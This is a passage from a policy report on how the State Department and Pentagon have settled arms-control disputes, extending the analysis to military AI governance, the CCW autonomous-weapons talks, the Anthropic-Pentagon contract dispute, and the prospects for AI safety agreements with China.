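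The formula also wrongly assumes that the disputes were independent. Four were about nuclear testing and three were about landmines, and Clinton decided four of them with many of the same advisers. The record shows that presidents have overruled the Pentagon on arms control more than once or twice, but it can't support a more precise win rate.

### Someone on the inside

The cases are more useful for studying what the winners had that the losers lacked. The clearest difference is a split among the officials responsible for the weapon.

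Richard Nixon's first term comes closest to a controlled comparison. In 1969 his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, sided with State against the Joint Chiefs over biological weapons, and the chiefs lost. During the same years, American negotiators could have sought a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets, as part of SALT I, the first agreement limiting American and Soviet long-range missiles. Steven Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, a study of how domestic politics limits arms control, writes that Nixon and Henry Kissinger did not pursue the ban, in part because Laird and the chiefs strongly opposed it. Gerard Smith, who led ACDA and the American delegation, blamed the lack of a ban on the military's lack of interest, while Kissinger blamed the Soviets. The comparison is imperfect because the services wanted MIRVs far more than they wanted biological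 weapons.

The other cases mostly fit this pattern. According to Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara supported a complete test ban in 1963 because he thought the United States was ahead in the technology and a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs did not fully support Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger on missile defence in 1987, and the Pentagon's leaders seem to have differed over landmines in 2014. In all three cases the State Department lost, the defense secretary and the serving military leaders appear to have been united.

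The Pentagon was also united in 1993 and for most of the summer of 1995, and it lost both times. But Hazel O'Leary's Energy Department opposed it in both cases, so an agency responsible for the weapons was still saying the country could manage with the limit.

No documented win came from diplomats alone. This is probably the most useful finding in the table, but it is somewhat suspect because anyone who codes cases already knowing the outcomes can usually find a factor that seems to explain them.

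### Weapons the services could spare

The State Department's chances also improve when the military doesn't much want the weapon. Steven Miller complained that many arms-control agreements had either banned weapons from places that had none, such as Antarctica and the seabed, or limited weapons that nobody had much reason to use. The three losses all concerned something the Pentagon valued: multiple warheads, the mixed mine systems that Clinton refused to give up, and the option of using nuclear weapons first.

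Chester argues that a small weapon can be harder to give up than a large one. A country that cuts its nuclear warheads from 1,000 to 500 loses little, since one or two would devastate an enemy, but an officer defending a valley would notice the same cut in mines. This is a good account of Army doctrine, but American forces have hardly laid a mine since 1991.

The zero-yield ban is the main counterexample. The reasoning also risks being circular, because people tend to infer that the services could spare a weapon from the fact that they gave it up. A fair test needs evidence from before the decision. For landmines, the Pentagon's own 1996 review found little concern about losing dumb mines outside Korea and the Gulf. For small nuclear tests, the earlier evidence suggests that the services could not spare them.

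### Presidents who had already promised

A president's earlier commitment to a limit did not ensure that the State Department prevailed, and the department sometimes won without one. Kennedy, Carter and Clinton had all committed to some version of the limit in dispute. Kennedy got only a partial test ban, Carter got no treaty, and Clinton won on nuclear tests but refused the landmine treaty three years after calling for the elimination of mines. Two of the department's four full wins came under Republican presidents who had made no such commitment, and one of them, Reagan, wanted the looser reading of the ABM Treaty.

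A president's commitment may matter more at an earlier stage, by starting the dispute in the first place. If a president has no interest in a limit, his officials have little reason to spend months fighting the Pentagon over it. Goodby is sure there would have been no treaty in 1963 without Kennedy's personal intervention.

Timing may also matter. Steven Miller estimated that elections and changes of government could spoil two years out of every four, partly because a new administration needs about a year to review its predecessor's policies. His point about the first year fits the cases here poorly. Nixon renounced biological weapons ten months after taking office, and Clinton extended the testing moratorium less than six months into his presidency.

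### Outside pressure

Congress helped most when it controlled money or had already passed a law. In 1993 a statute required the laboratories to justify each test, and in 1987 Reagan's advisers warned him that Congress could cut the missile-defence budget. Letters and unpassed bills helped much less. In 1997 a majority of senators sponsored limits on landmines and most NATO allies wanted a ban, but Clinton still refused.

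Allies have pushed both for and against arms control. Goodby thinks steady pressure from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, helped stop Kennedy's advisers from delaying the test ban until a second term. In 2016, allied objections counted against a no-first-use pledge.

General public support seems to count for little on its own. In the week that New START expired, NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reported that 91 percent of Americans supported limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The figure comes from a YouGov poll for two groups that favour arms control.

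### What the military gets in return

All eight wins and partial wins required concessions. Goodby records that in July 1963 each of the chiefs, speaking as the head of his own service, said that even the limited test ban was not in the national interest. They then accepted it in exchange for Kennedy's four safeguards. Steven Miller describes this as normal practice, in which a president has to accommodate internal critics or compensate them elsewhere.

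Offering the Pentagon concessions in exchange for its support works when there is a close substitute to offer. Under a ban on one kind of nuclear test, the Pentagon can be offered other kinds of test, or lasers and computers. The landmine treaty allowed no exceptions, so Clinton had much less to offer. Concessions can also cancel much of an agreement's benefit. In return for supporting SALT I, Laird and the chiefs demanded a broad programme of new strategic weapons, and the number of American warheads ready for use doubled between 1971 and 1980.

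Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, explain with a formal model why some presidents pay more than others. Each politician in the model wants both domestic consumption and influence abroad. If the country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and its adversary spends *f*, the politician's satisfaction is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*),

where *g* measures how hawkish he is. Suppose the adversary spends 10 percent. A dove with a *g* of 0.4 would be happiest spending 10 percent too, while a hawk with a *g* of 0.9 would want 20. If the country now spends 15 percent, the dove would like to cut whether or not the adversary keeps its side of a treaty. Senators know this, so his assurance that a treaty is safe tells them very little.

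Doves can win support for a treaty by getting a hawk to endorse it. A hawkish senator would not want the country to disarm alone, so his endorsement is credible even when everybody knows he got something in return, usually military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

The treaties Kreps and colleagues examined fit this fairly well. Nixon backed a new missile submarine and the B-1 bomber to get SALT I through, but Kissinger said the administration was "determined to do" both "anyway". Carter had to offer concessions he didn't want for the next treaty, SALT II. He had won over the Joint Chiefs by the time of the hearings and was close to a deal with Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended his chances of ratification. Obama got New START through the Senate by 71 votes to 26 after agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal.

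Kreps and colleagues conclude that the Joint Chiefs' support is necessary for ratification but not always sufficient. In 1999, for example, the chiefs supported Clinton on the test ban treaty, but the Senate rejected it.

Presidents may give up so much to win over the military because its opposition hurts them more than its support helps. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) ran survey experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews, telling some people what senior officers thought about military interventions abroad. Hearing that officers opposed an intervention raised public opposition more than hearing that they endorsed one raised support. The same may not hold for treaties, which most voters know far less about, but if it does, it would explain why Clinton worried about a rupture with the chiefs even with retired generals on his side.

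### Bargaining between departments, or the president's choice?

Political scientists have argued for half a century about whether departments matter much. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, became the standard statement of the view that they do, and Morton Halperin and others developed the same approach. On this view, policy results from bargaining between officials who want different things, largely because they run different organisations. Its best-known slogan is "where you stand depends on where you sit". A foreign ministry should therefore favour diplomacy, and generals should favour force.

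Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, replied that this excuses presidents from responsibility. The president picks department heads, decides who can speak to him and can dismiss anyone who resists. During the missile crisis Kennedy relied on his brother, whose job as attorney general didn't entitle him to take part. He also vetoed his advisers' decision to bomb a Cuban missile site after it shot down an American plane. Krasner argued that departments set policy by themselves only where the president isn't paying attention.

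He also pointed out that senior officials often don't take the position their department would suggest. In 1966 and 1967 the defense secretary wanted diplomacy over Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military. The arms-control cases include many similar reversals, and a guess at State's position based on its diplomatic role would have been right about half the time. McNamara wanted a complete test ban, Laird wanted to give up germ weapons, and the secretary of state opposed O'Leary in 1993.

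The slogan describes the Joint Chiefs much more accurately. They resisted the stricter limit, at least at first, in nearly every dispute where their view is known, under presidents of both parties. Bargaining also explains the last column of the table, because a president who could simply get his way would not need to make concessions.

Reagan's behaviour in 1987 doesn't easily fit Krasner's theory. The president wanted to move to the looser reading immediately, but he ordered consultations after a leak and warnings about Congress. Krasner could answer that Reagan valued his budget more than a quick test, but any choice a president makes can be described as a reflection of his values, so the theory doesn't predict much.

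Krasner's point about attention holds up well. The clearest example is cluster munitions, which presidents mostly left alone, so successive defense secretaries wrote and rewrote the rules. Krasner also conceded that departments have more power over how a decision is carried out. Allison suggested that even in the missile crisis, the Navy may not have moved its blockade line closer to Cuba when Kennedy told it to.

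A newer approach focuses on what departments know rather than what they want. Schub's *Informing the Leader* argues that busy leaders rely on specialised advisers to gather information. Some report on an adversary's politics, which are hard to assess, and others on its military strength, which is easier. Schub offers this as an alternative to Allison for international crises, not for arms control, but it also fits the arguments over landmines and nuclear tests, in which the Pentagon's expertise was in the weapons and State's was in the other governments.

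### Was ACDA in a better position?

A separate agency could argue for arms control when State would not. In 1963, Goodby recalls, Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons, and other diplomats were busy with a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet. Most of the department's test-ban advocates had moved to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) when Congress created it. ACDA drafted the limited test-ban treaty and cleared it with the other departments when hardly anyone thought Moscow would accept it. Goodby, who worked at ACDA and may overrate it, believes that without the agency the treaty would probably have waited for a second Kennedy term.

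Other judgements of ACDA are less favorable. Steven Miller, who cites Duncan Clarke's 1979 book on the agency's effectiveness, called it "a weak player in its own game". The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* reports that by the 1980s the most influential arms-control advisers worked at State. Paul Nitze, who argued for the strict reading of the ABM Treaty, was one of them.

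Drezner describes a trade-off in *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy* that fits ACDA's history. An agency built around an idea has a better chance of surviving if insulated from other departments, but is then unlikely to shape policy broadly. ACDA outlasted the Cold War, but it had its clearest successes when a president wanted the policies it proposed. Rivalry with State also hurt it. Krepon recalls in *ACDA* that an internal review early in the Clinton years favoured strengthening the agency, but State kept pressing to absorb it.

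### The disputes that left no record

Every estimate above depends on which disputes became visible. Kreps and colleagues list fifteen major arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow since 1945, but the eleven disputes involve only four of them. Someone at the Pentagon very likely objected to something in the other eleven treaties.

Many of those objections probably ended in a quiet compromise. Steven Miller notes that the chiefs have generally supported treaties once a president signs them, because they have already got what they needed while officials were drafting the American position. A treaty like that looks like agreement between the departments, or even like a State Department success, when the Pentagon may have removed the parts it disliked a year earlier. Other arguments simply stall. Under the first President Bush, the interagency committee that was supposed to settle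 arms-control questions found decisions "pretty hard to come by", according to the Stimson Center's *Does the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency Have a Future?*

Officials also keep some proposals to themselves. Shultz would not discuss his 1987 plan for limits on space weapons even in the White House, and it is known only because the papers for the meeting survived. The Heritage Foundation complained that State had tried to open talks with Moscow on limiting missile-defence tests without telling Reagan, until White House staff alerted him.

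As a rough illustration, suppose the arms-control side dropped one other proposal for each of the eleven recorded disputes because it expected to lose. It would then have between 4 and 8 wins in 22 attempts, and Laplace's rule would lower its chance of winning the next one from 38 to 69 percent to 21 to 38 percent. The figure of one dropped proposal per dispute is invented, and the real number could be much higher. Unrecorded concessions by the Pentagon would push the estimate back up.

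## Has the State Department restrained the Pentagon on military AI?

There is no public record of the State Department trying to stop the Pentagon from building or using a military AI system. In 2023, State asked other governments to adopt rules much like those the Pentagon had already written for itself. By 2026, American diplomats in Geneva were removing similar rules from an international text. The most public fight over limits on American military AI was between the Pentagon and the company Anthropic.

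### The Pentagon's own rules

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. The directive permits such weapons under certain conditions, though people often mistake it for a ban. The weapons must be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate, and a commander can exercise that judgment when launching a weapon, well before it selects a target.

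Many autonomous weapons also need approval from Pentagon under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, are exempt if an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. The State Department has no role in the reviews or in decisions to waive them.

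Defense Secretary Mark Esper had also adopted five ethical principles in February 2020, which required the Pentagon's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles cover software that recommends targets or sorts intelligence, as well as weapons.

### What the Political Declaration added

Three weeks after the Pentagon reissued its directive, American diplomats took the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) to a summit in The Hague. State's arms-control bureau issued the declaration, a set of legally non-binding principles for other governments to endorse. Breaking Defense (2023) traced its contents to Pentagon policies, and a comparison of the texts supports this. The commitments below come from the final version of November 2023, which is summarised in AGORA's *Political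 Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI rules.

| Commitment in the Declaration | What the Pentagon already required |
|---|---|
| Use military AI in line with international law | Legal reviews under Directive 3000.09 |
| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Senior approval at two stages under the directive |
| Reduce unintended bias | "Equitable" principle of 2020 |
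| Make methods and data open to audit | "Traceable" principle of 2020 |
| Train staff to understand a system's limits | Training rules in the directive |
| Define each system's uses and test it thoroughly | "Reliable" principle of 2020, and the directive's testing rules |
| Build in safeguards, such as a way to shut a system down | "Governable" principle of 2020 |
| Announce the commitment and discuss it with other governments | Nothing equivalent |

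Much of the Declaration's wording on audits, testing and shutdown is nearly identical to Esper's principles. Its oversight provisions are weaker than the directive's, since they name no officials and set no point at which officials must approve a weapon. The new commitments were mostly diplomatic and did not limit what the Pentagon could build. A government would say publicly that it accepted the principles and keep discussing them with others. It would also consider how military AI might help protect civilians.

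The Pentagon had no obvious reason to object to the Declaration, and its own news service promoted it in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). So the Declaration was not a win for State over the Pentagon, because the two were not in dispute.

The Declaration could still do some good abroad, because a government that had never properly tested military AI or asked its lawyers about it would have to start doing so to keep its word. But State was also offering the Declaration in place of a treaty. A department spokesman told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, because governments still had basic disagreements. The United States worried that a treaty would keep law-abiding countries from using technology that might save lives. This position, taken under Biden, resembles State's defence of the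 Pentagon's policy on cluster munitions.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Vergun reported 47 endorsements three weeks later, and there were 54 by March 2024. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), State hosted 161 people from 60 countries that month at the first plenary meeting, where the endorsing states planned three working groups led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not. No second plenary appears to have followed, and there is little public evidence of what the working groups achieved.

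### Human control over nuclear weapons

The February 2023 version of the Declaration called for governments to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November version left this out. Even this provision had not gone further than the Pentagon, which had already promised in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. Britain and France had made the same promise.

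Russia and China had not made a similar statement, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior official in State's arms-control bureau, publicly urged them to do so. The same month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to talk about AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

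The White House and the State Department both pressed for this, and it's hard to separate their shares of the credit. No Pentagon objection is known, and one would be surprising, because the Pentagon had already accepted what China was being asked to accept in the statement. Neither government defined human control or offered any way to check on it, and the sentence doesn't cover AI in the warning systems that would alert a president to an attack.

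The domestic rule behind the promise has since become less clear. Guidance that accompanied Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions. In June 2026 Trump replaced that memorandum "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does not mention nuclear weapons. A similar principle remains in law because Congress included it in the annual defence act in December 2024. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon wants to let AI make launch decisions.

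### The summit in Spain

The 2023 Hague summit became a series called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The United States endorsed the closing documents in 2023 and 2024 but refused to endorse the one from the third summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026.

Thirty-five of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration on military AI, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, still without the United States or China. By comparison, the 2024 document received more than 60 endorsements, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute.

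The text's 20 principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Governments would share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security". Nearly all of this was in the declaration that State had promoted internationally three years earlier, so the content does little to explain the refusal. The Trump administration had also declined to sign the closing statement of a civilian AI summit in Paris in February 2025, which suggests a general dislike of such documents. No account has emerged of State arguing for a signature.

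### Fifteen hours of edits in Geneva

The CCW has had an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons since 2016. Its latest task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Governments could therefore draft treaty-like text without having agreed to make a treaty. In September 2025, 42 of them said in a joint statement that the draft was ready for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes the statement as a high point of the session.

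The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the last day three diplomats told a Reuters reporter that American and Russian opposition had put the outcome in doubt (Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The *Washington Post* later pieced together what had happened from documents and three people familiar with the talks, as NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) recounts. A longer summary of the same report, InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), describes about 15 hours of changes by the two delegations. They removed:

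- a requirement that autonomous systems work "predictably" and "reliably";
- a provision on ethical considerations in the use of AI in weapons;
- a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

The Americans and the Russians each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations had, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up. The session was closed to cameras and campaigners. In the early hours of 5 September the members agreed on a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called "significantly watered down".

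It is odd that the American delegation fought the word "reliably", since the United States evidently accepted reliability as a requirement at home. Under Directive 3000.09, testers must show that an autonomous weapon works as expected in realistic conditions. In a memorandum three months before the session, Trump told agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The delegation probably objected to putting the requirement in an international text that might become law.

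Another possible reason is the timing of the Pentagon's update to Directive 3000.09. In the June memorandum, the White House also gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it, and the deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the Geneva session was due to end. If the delegation had accepted language close to the old directive, the Pentagon might have had less freedom to write a new one. This is an inference from the dates, and no leaked instruction confirms it.

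### The review conference in November

The CCW's members met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, but most governments thought those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

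*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting through the last night. The word "protocol", which would have meant a treaty, was replaced by "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate". Russia refused the word, and by half past three it had been changed to "elaborate" and a mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and his headline blames both countries. But in his account Russia made the final refusals, and the Americans may have been content to let it.

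The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Under the consensus rule, the United States or Russia can still block a treaty.

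### Who was speaking for the United States?

State normally leads American delegations to the CCW, and Pentagon lawyers sit on them. September's press accounts attribute the edits to American diplomats or representatives and do not identify which department employed the ten or so lawyers. These accounts do not establish that the Pentagon sent them all to overrule a reluctant State Department. State's own spokesman rejected a treaty in 2023, under a Democratic president and Secretary of State Antony Blinken.

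No memo, leak or resignation has revealed a disagreement between the departments about the talks. Evidence of one may still emerge, because the papers behind a delegation's instructions usually take decades to come out. On present evidence, though, the talks belong with the decisions on which State and the Pentagon agreed.

The Pentagon has strong reasons to avoid limits on its use of AI. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November calls for the command to start operating by 1 October 2027. Under the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

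The new version of Directive 3000.09 had not appeared by late September and does not seem to have come out since. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, includes an assessment by Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities. He considered an update sensible and said officials had expected one anyway, but he thought everything depended on its contents. Trump's order leaves the rewriting to the secretary of war and does not require him to consult State.

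### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using its Claude AI models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, and Anthropic went to court.

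Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person involved, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, he said the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of someone's life. The company did not oppose military work in general. According to a *Washington Post* report summarised by InternetUA, the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

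The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either forbidden use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Commanders, unlike a company's executives, answer to an elected president. The Pentagon also worried that a company might restrict or switch off a system during a war. Trump's June memorandum addresses this by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

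The argument about accountability is serious, and it would apply equally to a company whose limits were foolish. Its weak point is the word "lawful", because no American statute bans autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. The directive allows an autonomous weapon that passes review, so the company's limit was stricter than the government's. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official and Horowitz's co-author, thinks Congress should set the limits. He points out that the memorandum doesn't settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has that authority.

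The June memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. They must report these waivers to the national security adviser, Marco Rubio, who is also secretary of state, but they don't need his approval.

State is not known to have taken a side between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Its visible role was as a customer that moved its staff chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The White House memorandum that followed gave the secretary of state one specific task on AI, which was to develop a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI and sharing intelligence findings with them.

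## What should AI safety advocates expect from the State Department?

AI safety advocates can expect the State Department to draft and promote rules that the Pentagon already follows, but to give very little help with anything stricter while Donald Trump is president. Their most promising request at the moment is an exchange of safety information with China, though the Treasury has been more visible than State on that subject.

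The table gives rough odds that each of four requests will succeed before the next president takes office in January 2029. The arms-control side has usually done best when someone responsible for the weapon agreed with it, the services could spare the weapon, and the military got something in return. The odds are judgements about how well each request meets those conditions, adjusted for what Trump has said. Past win rates alone would overstate the odds, because most of the earlier disputes arose under presidents who were at least open to the proposed limit.

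| Request | Chance by January 2029 | How a later president could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States endorses a new multinational, non-binding norm that matches Pentagon practice | 25 percent | Ignore it |
| The United States bans a military use of AI that the services value | 3 percent | Rewrite the policy, unless Congress has made it law |
| The United States ratifies a binding treaty on frontier AI | Under 1 percent | Give notice and leave |
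| The United States and China confirm an exchange of AI testing methods | 60 percent | Stop talking |

### A norm that matches Pentagon practice

The Pentagon would have little reason to object to a norm based on its own directive and ethical principles. State wrote such a norm in 2023, apparently without offering the military anything in return. Under Trump, the obstacle is the White House. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

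Trump seems more willing to make this kind of promise directly to another leader. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In one sentence, Bessent gave two different standards, that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Read literally, the first could rule out a drone that picks its own targets. The second might only require a general to approve the drone's operation.

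Later in the interview Bessent spoke only of not launching a "major military operation" without a human, so he probably meant the weaker standard. The Pentagon can easily accept that standard, since its directive already lets a commander exercise human judgement at launch.

A president who liked international agreements could probably get the Pentagon to accept a multinational norm within a year. A successor could then let it lapse without renouncing it, which seems to be happening to the 2023 Political Declaration.

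### A ban on something the services value

In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

The Pentagon's civilian leaders and the Joint Chiefs would very likely fight a ban on weapons that target people. If the planned Autonomous Warfare Command opens, it will join them to protect its own budget and mission.

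A ban on unpredictable systems has better prospects. Commanders don't want a weapon that might attack their own troops, and the Pentagon already requires realistic testing. Such a ban would resemble the one on persistent landmines, which took away a crude weapon but let the military keep a better one. But in September 2026 American negotiators in Geneva helped remove the words "predictably" and "reliably" from a draft text, so even this modest ban would probably need an order from the president.

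A president who wanted the Pentagon to accept a ban on weapons that target people could offer several safeguards:

- an exemption for defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles;
- permission to keep AI that finds targets, provided a person approves each strike;
- money for testing and for more secure communications;
- a right to withdraw if an adversary uses the banned weapon.

Human approval of each strike is the closest available substitute, but a drone that needs permission to strike is useless when an enemy jams its radio link to the operator. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy, and funding better radios would only partly solve the problem.

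Under a president who wanted such a ban, its chances might rise to about one in six. If the ban were only a presidential policy, the next president could cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Obama's and Biden's landmine limits.

### A binding treaty on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A typical treaty proposal would cap the computing power a developer may use to train one. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would probably object because they use these models, and the Commerce Department and the companies would probably object because the companies sell them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Even if all these objections disappeared,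 34 senators could block the treaty.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how such a treaty might end, which is the part most likely to interest the military. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. Finke recommends keeping the cap for a fixed period, then letting it rise once AI development meets safety conditions set by a new international organisation. A country could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

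The notice period is based on how long data centres take to build. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the treaty started building one to catch up, the signatories would need to be free to respond before it finished.

The Pentagon wanted an easy exit from the nuclear test ban too, and settled for an annual review of the warheads. A natural equivalent for AI would be an annual review of whether the United States was losing its lead.

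The exit terms would also weaken the treaty. Finke warns that companies expecting a cap to expire could spend those years preparing to expand. A cap on computing power also wouldn't stop progress while it lasted, because better algorithms and training data would keep improving the models. Ratification would give less protection than it seems to. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without a Senate vote, and a future president could leave this one in four months.

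### Safety information for China

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes a meeting in New York that September between Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, shortly before Xi's summit at the White House. American officials proposed that each country notify the other about AI incidents that affect national security. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents.

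On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Lonergan points out that none of this is arms control, because it comes with no verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development. These limits also give the plan a good chance, because they mean it takes nothing away from the Pentagon.

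No agency has publicly objected, but intelligence officials might worry that explaining how Americans test a model for dangerous abilities would also reveal which abilities it has. In a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing, summarised in a review by Hatz (2025), Jeffrey Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology takes closer technical work and more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. An alert about a runaway model would therefore be easier to share than the details of a test.

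The Clinton administration's 1995 draft rules for scientific cooperation with Russia, which excluded classified subjects and weapons design, would work quite well for AI. Former officials also told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, an argument that should appeal to the intelligence agencies.

The plan still lacks detail. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which gives them an early chance to settle these questions. But the plan depends on the two leaders staying on good terms, and either could end it by refusing to answer the other's calls.

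### Is arms control the right comparison?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear comparison. They cover the early history of nuclear technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these categories is about how departments within one government settle on a position, so the research helps to show which agreements might work between countries but is much less useful for judging whether State could persuade the Pentagon to accept one.

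Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that comparing AI governance to nuclear non-proliferation inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Horowitz is a former Pentagon official, so his view is also some evidence of how sympathetic insiders think. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) instead calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template", though it concedes that nobody can yet carry out arms control for AI safely.

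Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, because we can learn from failures too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In his March 2026 testimony, DiNanno said that one task of the State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats was "promoting American AI security as the international gold standard". China could easily see that goal the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

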